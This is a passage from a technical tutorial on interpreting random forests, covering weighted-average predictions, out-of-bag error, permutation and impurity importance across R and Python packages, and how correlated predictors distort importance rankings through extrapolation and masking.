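# Explaining random forest predictions: permutation importance, partial dependence and local effect methods

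## What a random forest computes and what can be asked of it

A random forest predicts an outcome from a table of data. It grows several hundred decision trees, each on a slightly different version of the table, and averages their predictions. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the method its standard form in *Random Forests* (2001), and it has stayed popular because it predicts well on ordinary tabular data with little tuning. But nobody can read through how a forest reaches a prediction, because a single prediction typically takes tens of thousands of operations (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021, *MDA for random forests*). Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

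People can treat the forest as a function. They feed it rows, collect the predictions, change something, and compare. Here a *row* is one case in the table, the *response* is the outcome to predict, and the *predictors* are the input columns.

### From one tree to a forest

A tree starts with all the training rows in one group. The algorithm tries every possible cut point on every predictor, splitting the rows into those at or below the cut and those above it, and keeps the split that leaves the responses in each new group closest to that group's mean. It then splits each new group in the same way until a stopping rule applies. The final groups are called leaves. A new row follows the cuts to one leaf, and the tree's prediction is the mean training response there, or the most common class if the response is a category. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024)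 shows a tree for heart disease, grown on data from 270 patients. It uses only serum cholesterol and one electrocardiogram reading, and its three cuts divide the plane of those two predictors into four rectangles with one prediction each.

The algorithm picks each cut for its immediate benefit and never revises it. Changing a few rows of the training data can therefore alter the first cut and everything below it, which makes single trees unstable.

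A forest makes use of this instability. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample by picking as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. At each cut, it considers only a random subset of the predictors, commonly a third of them or the square root of their number. Breiman grew the trees to full size without pruning them. In regression, the forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, and in Breiman's classification forests it was the class predicted by the most trees.

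The random choice of candidate predictors looks wasteful, and a short formula explains why it helps. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Growing more trees shrinks only the second term. Shrinking the first requires making the trees less alike, and they will be very alike if one strong predictor takes the top cut in all of them. Excluding that predictor from some of the cuts makes the trees differ more, because those cuts must use other predictors.

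Software does not always follow Breiman's procedure. According to *Ensembles*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the library's regression forests by default consider every predictor at every cut, which removes this second source of randomness, and its classification forests average class probabilities, whereas Breiman's counted votes. Two people who each report on "a random forest" for the same table may therefore be explaining rather different functions.

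### Every prediction is a weighted average

Since a tree predicts the mean of a leaf and a forest averages trees, the whole forest reduces to an average of training responses. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, write this out. For a new row x and training responses y₁ to yₙ,

prediction(x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ.

In a single tree, if training row i is in the same leaf as x, its weight wᵢ(x) is one divided by the number of training rows in that leaf. Otherwise, its weight is zero. With bootstrap samples, a row drawn twice for a tree counts twice. In the forest, wᵢ(x) is the average of these weights over all the trees.

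In a forest of two trees, a new row might land in a leaf of the first tree whose training responses are 10, 20 and 30, so that tree predicts 20. In the second tree, it might land in a leaf whose responses are 20 and 40, so that tree predicts 30. The forest averages the two and predicts 25. A weighted average of the training responses gives the same prediction, with weights of 5/12 on 20, 3/12 on 40, and 2/12 each on 10 and 30.

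The weights are never negative and sum to one, so a regression forest cannot predict anything above the largest training response or below the smallest. If the most expensive house in the training table sold for 900,000, no house will get a higher prediction. Beyond the outermost split on floor area, further changes in floor area don't affect the prediction. Linear regression also combines training responses linearly, but some of its weights can be negative, so its predictions can keep rising or falling beyond the range of the data.

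Nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the responses of the k most similar training rows, has the same form as a forest's prediction, and *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) treats the two methods side by side for that reason. A forest differs in that its neighbourhoods depend on the training responses, which guided the cuts. Two rows can therefore differ greatly on an irrelevant predictor and still share most of their leaves.

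### Out-of-bag error, and when not to explain a forest

A bootstrap sample of n rows misses any given row with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 unless n is very small. Each tree therefore has *out-of-bag observations*, the roughly one-third of training rows that were not used to grow it. A fair prediction for a training row averages only the trees whose samples missed that row. Comparing these predictions with the actual responses across all rows gives the out-of-bag error, which Breiman believed removes the need to set aside a test set.

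The out-of-bag prediction for a row uses only about a third of the trees, which makes a small forest look less accurate than it is. Bénard and colleagues proved that, for a forest that samples without replacement, this gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of trees. Adding a few hundred trees takes little computation.

In classification, the out-of-bag error can have a second bias that adding trees does not remove. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, simulated two equally common classes unrelated to the predictors, so that the true error rate was 50%. With 20 rows and 1,000 predictors, the out-of-bag error exceeded the error on fresh data by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the number of candidate predictors at each cut. With 1,000 rows and 10 predictors, the excess disappeared. On six real genomic data sets, with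 20 or 30 training rows, it was about five points. The bias arises because, in a small balanced table, a sample that misses a row of class A tends to contain too many rows of class B, so the trees used for that row's out-of-bag prediction tend to favour the wrong class. Ordinary cross-validation has the same bias. Fixing the class proportions in every tree's sample removes most of it. Both biases make the forest look less accurate than it is, which is safer for a check than making it look more accurate.

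A forest's predictions should be checked on new data before they are explained. Explanation methods describe the function that the forest computes, and if that function predicts badly, even an accurate description of it has little to do with the data. The developers of scikit-learn warn in *Permutation feature importance* that a predictor of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted three models, one of them a random forest, to data generated from the formula X1² + X2 − 5·X1·X2 plus noise. The forest had a low error on its training rows and a much higher one on new rows, and its curves for each predictor's effect were jagged, especially near the ends of the range. A support vector machine (a smoother kind of model) did well on both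 sets of rows and gave curves close to the truth.

The training error would hide poor predictive performance, because fully grown trees nearly reproduce the responses they were trained on. For regression, a convenient measure is one minus the ratio of the out-of-bag mean squared error to the variance of the response. At zero, the forest does no better than predicting the overall mean, and readers can learn nothing about the response from its explanations. There is no agreed value above which the explanations become safe to rely on.

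### Three questions about one forest

Suppose a forest predicts wages from age, education and years with the current employer. Permutation importance is the usual way to measure how much each predictor matters overall. It gives one number per predictor, the rise in prediction error after shuffling that predictor's values across the rows. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are two different ways to draw a curve of how the predicted wage changes as years with the employer increase. SHAP values explain a single prediction, such as why the forest predicted 41,000 for one employee, by dividing that prediction among the predictors. Molnar and colleagues sort the methods by whether they describe the whole data set or a single case, and by whether they measure an effect on the prediction or a contribution to accuracy.

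Answering one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others. A high importance score for age doesn't show whether the predicted wage keeps rising with age or rises and then falls. A predictor that matters little overall can also strongly affect a single prediction. If one worker in five hundred holds a pilot's licence, shuffling that column will barely change the average error, yet the licence may account for most of a pilot's predicted wage.

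### The fitted forest and the world

Molnar and colleagues also trained a boosted tree ensemble, a relative of the random forest, on twenty columns of noise to predict a response that was also noise. The model overfitted. SHAP values showed that its predictions relied on the noise columns, while permutation importance on test data showed that every column was irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the fitted function used those columns even though they carried no information about the response. An auditor who must account for a model already in use needs the SHAP result, even if the model is bad, whereas a scientist studying the response needs the permutation result.

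Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish three possible targets of an importance analysis: the single fitted model, the learning procedure, and the process that generated the data. Analyzing the learning procedure means finding what forests of this kind would rely on if trained repeatedly on fresh samples of the same size, which usually requires repeated refitting. An analyst can study the process that generated the data only through a model that comes close to the best possible prediction function. Most software output describes the single fitted model, but most of what people write about that output is about the process that generated the data.

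Even with the target fixed, "irrelevant" has several meanings. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines them separately and shows when they differ. For example, if a table records outdoor temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, a forest predicting electricity demand will split sometimes on one column and sometimes on the other, so changing the Fahrenheit value alone changes its output. Fahrenheit is therefore relevant by the functional definition, and it is also statistically associated with demand. But it is irrelevant by the conditional definition, because it adds no information given the Celsius column, and by the predictive definition, because a new forest trained without it would predict just as well. Whether intervening on a predictor would change the response is a separate question, and Burk and colleagues state that importance does not imply a causal effect.

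### Age and years in a job

Predictors often move together, and the Fahrenheit column is an extreme case. Age and years with the current employer also tend to rise together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024) reports that 70% of workers aged 16 to 19 in the United States had been with their employer for twelve months or less, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

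The spread of job tenure across the whole workforce, with its median of 3.9 years, is the *marginal distribution* of tenure. The spread among workers of a single age is a *conditional distribution*, and each age has its own. If two predictors are independent, the conditional distributions all equal the marginal one, so the distinction has no practical effect.

If we replace the tenure of a 20-year-old in the table with a value drawn from the whole workforce, she may end up with 25 years at her employer, which is more than her age. Getting a prediction for such a row is *extrapolation*, because its combination of values is far from any training row. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The forest still returns some average of training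 responses, and nothing in the output marks it as worthless. Drawing the 20-year-old's new tenure from workers of her own age avoids this, but it changes what the comparison measures. Extrapolation can also happen along a single predictor, when an evenly spaced grid includes values in a long gap between the bulk of the data and a few outliers.

Two predictors have an *interaction* when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For example, one more year with the employer might add more to the predicted wage at age 25 than at age 60. Predictors can be correlated in the data without interacting in the prediction function, and they can interact without being correlated.

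### A function with a known answer

With real data nobody knows what the correct explanation is, so it is hard to tell a flawed method from a flawed forest. Hooker and Mentch dealt with this by simulating from a linear function of ten predictors whose coefficients they had chosen themselves. A smaller function of the same type serves here as the running example:

f = X1 + X2 + 0.5·X3

All three predictors follow a standard normal distribution. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. There are no interactions.

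The marginal distribution of X2 is standard normal, so a value of −2 is not unusual. But among rows where X1 = 2, X2 has mean 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is a standard deviation of about 0.44. In those rows, a value of −2 would be almost nine standard deviations below that mean. No table of realistic size will contain a row like this, but pairing the two predictors at random will occasionally produce one.

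The correlation also means that "the effect of X1" can be read in two ways. If X1 rises by one unit while X2 and X3 stay fixed, f rises by 1. But f is on average 1.9 higher in rows where X1 is one unit higher, because X2 tends to be 0.9 higher in those rows too. Both numbers are correct, and a method for explaining predictions may be designed to estimate either.

This f is a known function, not a fitted forest. A forest trained on data from f would add its own errors. It would approximate smooth parts of f with steps, flatten at the ends where f keeps rising, and predict unreliably where rows are scarce. Applying a method directly to f shows what the method estimates without those errors. For methods that need a response to measure error, Y equals f plus independent noise with mean zero. Under squared error, the noise adds the same amount before and after a change to the predictors, so it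 cancels from the difference.

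## Ranking predictors by permutation importance

Shuffling one column keeps its values but breaks their link to the response and to the other columns. If the forest's error barely rises afterwards, the forest gained little accuracy from that predictor. Breiman introduced permutation importance together with the random forest, and people now use it for all kinds of fitted models because it requires only predictions and known responses.

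### The procedure

The calculation starts from a fitted forest, rows with known responses, and a measure of error. In outline, scikit-learn proceeds as follows.

1. Predict the response for every row and compute the baseline error e.
2. Shuffle the values of predictor j across the rows, and leave the other columns and the responses alone.
3. Feed the altered table to the same forest and compute the new error.
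4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, K times in all, which gives the errors e₁ to e_K.
5. Average these errors and subtract the baseline.

importance of j = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K)/K − e

The procedure then restores the column's original order and moves to the next predictor. The model is not retrained, so p predictors with K shuffles each require p × K + 1 rounds of prediction, including one for the baseline. The scikit-learn function uses scores for which higher is better, such as accuracy, so it instead subtracts the permuted score from the baseline score.

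### The score for a known function

In the running example, the response is f = X1 + X2 + 0.5·X3 plus noise with variance 1. If the model is f itself, the baseline mean squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 gives each row a value X1′ from another row and changes its prediction by X1′ − X1. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so the average squared change is 2. The error rises from 1 to 3, so the importance of X1 is 2. X2 has the same importance. Shuffling X3 changes the prediction by only 0.5·(X3′ − X3), which has an average square of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the importance of X3 is 0.5.

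The scores 2, 2 and 0.5 are twice the squared coefficients. More generally, Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the importance averaged over all possible shuffles is twice the squared coefficient times the predictor's variance. The correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2 does not affect this result. The factor of two arises because shuffling replaces each value with a random one. Setting X1 to its mean of zero in every row would raise the error by only 1.

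The score depends on the test rows as well as on f, because the formula includes the variance. If the test rows came from a group in which X1 had half the standard deviation, its importance would drop from 2 to 0.5, even though f had not changed. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes no difference, because the coefficient shrinks to compensate.

Importance scores also cannot be read as shares of a total. The three scores add up to 4.5, while the variance of f is 4.05. In a scikit-learn example with real data, a linear model of diabetes progression has an R² (the share of the response's variance that a model explains) of 0.356 on held-out patients. The four leading predictors have importances of 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056 on the R² scale, which sum to 0.524. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the first of these by 0.356 and report that the predictor "accounts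 for 57% of the model's accuracy".

### Which error to measure

Squared error exaggerates the gap between strong and weak predictors compared with absolute error. If the running example had no noise, mean absolute error would give importances of about 1.13, 1.13 and 0.56, so X1 would score twice as high as X3 instead of four times. The order stays the same here, but it can change on real data. For the diabetes model, scikit-learn's developers listed only the predictors whose mean importance over 30 shuffles exceeded twice its standard deviation. Sex was listed under R² and squared error, but not under mean absolute percentage error. R² and mean squared error always give the same order, because the drop in R² is the increase in mean squared error divided by the variance of the response.

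The choice of error measure matters more in classification. Suppose 95% of patients are healthy and the forest predicts "healthy" for everyone, with probabilities from 55% to 99%. A shuffle that leaves every probability above 50% cannot change the error rate, so a predictor that separates high-risk from low-risk patients rather well may score zero. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, would get worse. *VIMP for Single or Grouped Variables* (Ishwaran and Kogalur), from the documentation of the R package randomForestSRC, includes examples of importance under the Brier score and under the G-mean, which combines the accuracies within each class so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. A sensible default is the error measure that people will use to judge the forest in practice.

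### Which rows to shuffle

Training rows are a poor choice for measuring permutation importance in a forest, because fully grown trees nearly reproduce their training responses. Even if all the predictors are noise, shuffling any column sends rows to leaves that store other responses, so the error rises sharply from its low baseline. Every noise column then looks important, whereas its importance on new rows would scatter around zero.

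The documentation of *permimp*, an R package for permutation importance, labels computing importance on the training data "not suggested" and offers out-of-bag data instead. Training scores are still useful for detecting overfitting. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a predictor that is important on the training data but not on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit.

That leaves a choice between held-out rows and out-of-bag observations. Bénard and colleagues prefer out-of-bag observations, because setting rows aside leaves fewer to train on and makes the forest less accurate. Held-out rows are better when the table contains several rows per patient or household. A tree's out-of-bag observations will then include near-copies of its training rows, so noise columns can again look important.

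Adding a column of random numbers before training gives a baseline for the importance scores. The scikit-learn developers, for example, added one random numerical and one random categorical column to a table of Titanic passengers. If a real predictor scores no higher than such columns, there is no sign that it is useful to the forest.

### How many shuffles

The score from a single shuffle depends partly on chance, and a useless predictor will often score slightly below zero because the shuffled values happened to fit better than the real ones. Scikit-learn shuffles each predictor five times by default, as the source code in Debian's *_permutation_importance.py* shows, while the developers' examples use 30 shuffles. A practical rule is to add shuffles until the order of the important predictors stops changing.

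Out-of-bag scores need fewer repeats because every tree gets its own shuffle, so a forest of 500 trees has already shuffled each column 500 times. In *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, the manual for the R package randomForest, Breiman, Cutler and colleagues call extra shuffles per tree "not very effective" and set the default at one. Ishwaran and Kogalur warn in *Fast Unified Random Forests for Survival, Regression, and Classification (RF-SRC)* that importance scores may still differ between runs, even with the same seed.

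The standard deviation across shuffles measures only the variation due to random shuffling, for one fitted forest on one set of rows. A forest trained on a new sample could produce scores that differ by far more than this standard deviation. To account for this, randomForestSRC can compute confidence intervals by repeating the analysis on subsamples of the data.

### Impurity importance and its bias

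Most forest software also offers impurity importance, which takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates the gain from each cut. In regression forests, this gain is the fall in the sum of squared deviations from the group mean. In classification forests, it is the fall in the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the classes are. Breiman and colleagues define a predictor's impurity importance as the total gain from all cuts on it, averaged over the trees.

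The algorithm keeps the best cut it finds, so a predictor with many possible cuts is more likely to look useful by chance. A predictor with two categories can split the rows in only one way. A continuous predictor with 120 distinct values has 119 possible cut points, and a predictor with 20 unordered categories can split the rows into two groups in 524,287 ways.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2006), in *Bias in Random Forest Variable Importance Measures*, measured this effect by simulating 120 rows with a coin-flip response and five predictors unrelated to it: one continuous, the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. All five should have scored alike, but over 1,000 repetitions impurity importance was strongly biased towards the continuous predictor and those with many categories. Impurity importance is also calculated from the training responses, so cuts that merely fit noise increase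 it.

The developers of scikit-learn write that permutation importance is not biased toward predictors with many categories, which is true of its average on unseen rows because shuffling an unrelated column makes no difference in expectation. Strobl and colleagues found, however, that the scores varied most from run to run for the predictor with 20 categories. Since an analyst has only one table, a useless predictor with many categories is more likely than other useless predictors to rank near the top. Strobl and colleagues got reliable results with trees that choose predictors by statistical tests and samples drawn without replacement.

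The R package ranger offers a faster fix, a corrected impurity score. According to R Documentation's *Ranger*, this score is unbiased with respect to the number and frequency of categories and almost as fast to compute as the ordinary one. The package's developer advises against using a forest grown with this option for prediction, because the correction may make its predictions less accurate. Bénard and colleagues consider impurity importance itself ill-defined unless the predictors are independent and the true function has no interactions. They cite a proof that it converges to a meaningful quantity under those conditions.

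### Three definitions in common software

Breiman described permutation importance in words, without a formula. Bénard and colleagues read the code of four popular packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three different definitions.

The simplest method, called Train/Test, measures the whole forest's error on separate test rows. All the trees make predictions from the same shuffled table, and the forest averages them as usual.

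In the Breiman-Cutler definition, the software shuffles the predictor's values among each tree's out-of-bag observations and records how much that tree's own error rises. The importance is the average rise over all trees.

The Ishwaran-Kogalur definition also shuffles each tree's out-of-bag observations separately, but it averages predictions across trees before measuring error. The software computes each row's out-of-bag prediction from the shuffled values and compares it with the response.

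Defaults have changed since that review, which covered package versions from around 2020. The current documentation gives this picture:

| Package | Whose error | On which rows | Default to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | whole forest | any table the user supplies | five shuffles, no scaling |
| randomForest | single trees | out-of-bag | divides by the standard deviation |
| ranger | single trees | out-of-bag, or a hold-out set | no scaling |
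| randomForestSRC | blocks of ten trees | out-of-bag, or new data | does not shuffle unless asked |

Ishwaran and Kogalur now list "anti" as the default type of importance. Instead of shuffling a predictor's values, it sends each observation to the opposite side of every split on that predictor. Users who want permutation importance must request "permute". The tutorial *Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods for Prediction and Variable Selection* points out that simply switching importance on gives the "anti" score.

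The blocks of ten trees are a compromise between the two out-of-bag definitions. In the running example, suppose every tree reproduced f exactly and k trees contributed to each row's average. Permutation would then replace the row's own X1 with the mean of k shuffled values, which has variance 1/k, so the importance of X1 would be 1 + 1/k. This equals 2 under the Breiman-Cutler definition, which uses one tree at a time, and is close to 1 under the Ishwaran-Kogalur definition, which uses hundreds. In a block of ten, a row is out-of-bag for about four trees, which gives roughly 1.3. Scores for the same function and data can therefore differ by a factor of about two, so raw values are not comparable across packages.

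### Dividing by the standard deviation

The randomForest package then divides the average rise in error by the standard deviation of that rise across the trees, unless the user turns this off. Boruta, an R package for selecting predictors, also uses the normalised score by default, as R Documentation's *ranger Random Forest importance adapters* states.

Bénard and colleagues call dividing by the standard deviation questionable. Shuffling a predictor without influence barely changes the error in any tree, so the average change and its standard deviation are both close to zero, and their ratio can be large. Suppose shuffling one predictor raises the error by 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and shuffling another raises it by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The scaled scores are 2 and 4, so the second predictor ranks higher even though it contributes little to the forest's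 accuracy. According to the manual, the software skips the division when the standard deviation is exactly zero, but it still divides by values that are merely small.

A second problem is that scaled scores may depend on the number of trees. If the divisor is a "standard error", as the manual also describes it, it shrinks with the square root of the number of trees. Growing four times as many trees would then double every scaled score without the forest relying any more on any predictor. Scaling also does little for the erratic scores of predictors with many categories. In their simulation, Strobl and colleagues found that it weakened the effect without substantially changing it. The unscaled score is better to report because it has a plain meaning, a rise in error.

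### What the scores converge to

With more and more data, a good forest approaches the true mean response, written m(X). Bénard and colleagues worked out what each definition of permutation importance approaches at the same time. For the Train/Test and Breiman-Cutler definitions, it is the average of

(m(X) − m(X with predictor j drawn independently))².

For the Ishwaran-Kogalur definition, the average over many trees turns the second term into a mean over all possible draws of predictor j, and the limit is the average of

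(m(X) − mean of m(X) over independent draws of predictor j)².

To make sense of these limits, the authors split them into parts using *total Sobol indices*. These come from sensitivity analysis, a field in which engineers study how uncertain inputs affect the output of a computer simulation. The total Sobol index of a predictor is the proportion of the response's variance that a model can no longer explain once it loses that predictor and makes the best use of the others. If V is the variance of the response, the limits are

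Train/Test and Breiman-Cutler: V × (total Sobol index) + V × (marginal total Sobol index) + third term

Ishwaran-Kogalur: V × (total Sobol index) + third term.

The marginal total Sobol index is calculated in the same way, but as if predictor j were independent of the others. The third term is the mean squared difference between two averages of m, both taken for given values of the other predictors. Predictor j follows its conditional distribution in one average and its marginal distribution in the other. The term is zero when the predictors are independent and grows with their dependence.

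In the running example, the first term is the variance of X1 given X2, which is 0.19. The second is the variance of X1 ignoring the correlation, which is 1. The third is the average squared difference between the mean of X1 given X2 and the mean of a shuffled X1. The former is 0.9·X2 and the latter is 0 for any value of X2, so the third term is the average square of 0.9·X2, which is 0.81.

| Predictor | V × total Sobol | V × marginal total Sobol | Third term | Train/Test, Breiman-Cutler | Ishwaran-Kogalur |
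|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| X3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Permutation importance gives X1, X2 and X3 scores of 2, 2 and 0.5, which makes X1 four times as important as X3. The total Sobol index ranks X3 above X1, because X2 can replace most of X1 but no other predictor can replace X3. To choose which column to drop with the least loss of accuracy, the total Sobol index is the right measure, and permutation importance would be misleading. Permutation importance is well suited to finding which predictors f responds to most strongly.

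When all predictors are independent, the three definitions give the same ranking. The first two terms are then equal and the third is zero, so Train/Test and Breiman-Cutler importance approach twice the total Sobol index times V, and Ishwaran-Kogalur importance approaches the total Sobol index times V. The rankings also agree when predictors are correlated but the function has no interactions, as in the running example, where the third term exactly offsets the decrease in the first.

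This balance fails when predictors are correlated and also interact. Bénard and colleagues analyse a function that equals X1·X2 when X3 is positive and X4·X5 when X3 is negative, with a weight on each product. Suppose both weights and all variances are 1. If X1 and X2 are independent, the first two terms for X1 are 0.5 each and its Breiman-Cutler importance approaches 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the first term falls to 0.095 and the third rises to 1.215, for a total of 1.81. The importance of X1 has nearly doubled even though X1 has become easier to replace. The third term exceeds the sum of the other two whenever the correlation is above about 0.71.

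The choice of software can also affect the ranking in this case. If X4 and X5 also have a correlation of 0.9, the paper's formulas give X1 and X3 the same Breiman-Cutler importance of 1.81. Under the Ishwaran-Kogalur definition, the importance is 1.31 for X1 and 0.905 for X3.

Bénard and colleagues conclude that all three definitions are misleading when predictors are dependent, because the third term has no clear interpretation. That seems too harsh for functions without interactions, where the sum has a simple meaning even though one of its terms does not. The criticism holds for functions with interactions, and an analyst rarely knows in advance whether the function that generated the data has them.

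These limits also assume conditions that often don't hold in practice. The trees must have far fewer leaves than training rows, which excludes the fully grown trees that Breiman used. Every combination of predictor values must have some chance of occurring, so that the forest eventually learns m everywhere, including at the combinations that shuffling creates. With strongly correlated predictors and an ordinary-sized dataset, the forest has to extrapolate to many of those combinations, and the resulting errors also affect the importance score.

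## How correlated predictors distort the ranking, and how to check

Correlation alone does not change the permutation importance of a known function without interactions, such as the running example. A fitted forest, however, has to extrapolate to many of the shuffled rows, and its errors there tend to push correlated predictors up the ranking. The forest can also use correlated predictors in place of each other, which pushes them down.

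### Ten predictors with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the upward push with their simulated linear function, in work that they published in a journal with Siyu Zhou in 2021. The response was

y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Every predictor was uniform between 0 and 1, so each had a variance of 1/12. All were independent except X1 and X2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. A predictor's true importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, which gives 0.17 for each of X1 to X5, 0.24 for X9 and 0.375 for X10, at either correlation.

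They trained a forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows and ranked the predictors by permutation importance. With independent predictors, all three models gave the correct order. When X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked them above X3, X4 and X5, although all five have the same coefficient. Both models also often ranked X1 and X2 above X9, whose true importance is 44% higher. The linear regression kept the correct order.

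The result for forests has held up better than the one for neural networks. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the simulation with other software, again with 2,000 rows. The forest's scores for X1 and X2 rose with the correlation, but those of the linear regression and the neural network stayed close to their values for independent predictors. These two models recovered the linear function almost exactly, so they also extrapolated it correctly. Their R² on new data was about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the forest.

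More data reduces the distortion but doesn't always remove it. In a variant of the simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of X1 and X2 to 0.8 and tried datasets of 100 to 5,000 rows. With ranks counted up from the least important predictor, X1, X2 and X8 should then share ranks 3 to 5, averaging 4. In small datasets, even a weak correlation lifted X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, especially in the out-of-bag scores. Larger datasets removed this error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average rank of X1 and X2 fell as the dataset grew but never dropped below 5.

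The same authors also ranked 14 predictors of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature was important by out-of-bag permutation importance, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the data with the temperature column shuffled before measuring the error. Nobody knows the true ranking for these data, but an analyst who kept only the top predictors might have chosen temperature instead of year, which the retrained forests ranked higher.

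### Predictions in an empty corner

A smaller case shows where the inflation comes from. Hooker and Mentch simulated y = X1 + noise and added a second predictor, X2, that had no influence on y but had a correlation of 0.9 with X1. Both predictors were uniform between 0 and 1, and each forest was trained on 200 rows. Plotted by X1 and X2, these rows lie in a band along the diagonal of a square, and the two corners where one predictor is high and the other low are empty. Shuffling X2 scatters the rows over the whole square, including those corners.

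A perfect model would not use X2, but a forest usually does. When X1 is not among the candidates for a cut, X2 is a good substitute because a cut at X2 = 0.5 separates low responses from high ones almost as well as a cut at X1 = 0.5.

Suppose a row has X1 = 0.1 and X2 = 0.1, and the shuffle changes its X2 to 0.9. The expected response is still 0.1, and a tree that cuts only on X1 still predicts about 0.1. But a tree that first cuts at X2 = 0.5 now sends the row to the upper half of the square, where most training rows have a high X1. Later cuts on X1 can at best group it with the upper-half rows that have the lowest X1, perhaps around 0.3, so the tree predicts about 0.3. If the tree also cuts at X2 = 0.75, the lowest X1 values in the row's region may be around 0.5. The forest's average prediction is therefore too high, and the error rises even though X2 is irrelevant.

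This is unavoidable because each leaf is a rectangle that must contain training rows, so a leaf that covers an empty corner has to stretch to the diagonal band. Some leaves stretch vertically and reach rows with a similar X1, while others stretch horizontally and reach rows with a similar X2 but a very different X1. Hooker and Mentch averaged predictions over 100 forests and drew lines of equal prediction. The lines were vertical inside the band, as they should be for a function of X1 alone, but turned diagonal outside it.

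They describe the same problem in terms of *potential nearest neighbours*, the training rows that could share a leaf with a given point. For a point in an empty corner, these include almost every training row. If the data filled the square, the point's potential nearest neighbours would all be close to it, and the forest's weighted average would use responses from similar rows.

This explains how an irrelevant predictor gains importance, but it does not fully explain why X1 and X2 both gained in the ten-predictor simulation, where they mattered equally. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the forest also cuts on the pair more often. The sum X1 + X2 has a variance of 0.17 if the two are independent, but about 0.32 if their correlation is 0.9, so cuts on either one remove more error. With more cuts, the forest approximates the effect of X1 in finer steps and flattens it less at the ends of the range.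 It approximates the effect of X3 more coarsely, so shuffling X3 changes the predictions less.

A forest cannot predict outside the range of its training responses, which limits its error on combinations of predictor values with no training data nearby. Other models have no such limit. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 predictors, many of them related. In a linear regression with interaction terms, one zoning variable had an importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. Its importance fell to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffle to plausible values. The forest's scores changed far less under the same restriction. Correlated predictors are therefore a reason to check a forest's ranking, but they don't prove it wrong.

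### Masking

Suppose again that y = X1 + noise and that X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, but now let both be standard normal. If a forest used only X1, the importance of X1 would be 2 and that of X2 would be 0. If the forest instead divides its cuts evenly and in effect computes 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, it predicts nearly as well because the two columns are so similar. The importance measured on the whole forest then falls to 0.55 for X1, a loss of almost three quarters, and rises to 0.45 for X2, even though X2 is irrelevant.

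A predictor's importance score falls quickly as more predictors can stand in for it. If the table held ten identical copies of X1, each with a tenth of the weight, shuffling one copy would change the prediction by only a tenth as much as before. Squared error depends on the square of that change, so each copy would score 0.02. An analyst could then discard all ten, even though together they carry all the information about the response.

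Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, call this masking and illustrate it with the Seeds data, a table of 210 wheat kernels from three varieties. It has seven predictors: area, perimeter, compactness, kernel length, kernel width, an asymmetry coefficient and the length of the groove in the kernel. Compactness measures how close the outline is to a circle, and the formula for it is

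compactness = 4π × area / perimeter².

The permutation importance of compactness was close to zero. Compactness helps to tell the varieties apart when it is the only predictor, but it adds little to a forest that also uses area and perimeter.

Zhou and colleagues consider this score unreasonable. Whether it is depends on the question. For someone deciding which measurements to stop taking, a score near zero is useful, because compactness costs nothing to compute from the other two. It would mislead a botanist who concluded that kernels of the three varieties have the same shape. (Compactness got a small positive score from their corrected method, which removes related predictors before measuring importance.)

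They found more scores near zero in medical data. Alkaline phosphatase and total protein scored almost nothing among 579 patients in an Indian liver study, as did age, sex and exercise-induced angina among 303 heart patients. The authors argue that these scores must be wrong because doctors know all of these predictors to be important. This evidence is weaker than the Seeds example, because a predictor can matter in medicine generally and still add little to a forest's predictions for the patients in one dataset. With a few hundred rows, a low score may also be partly due to chance.

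### Which distortion wins

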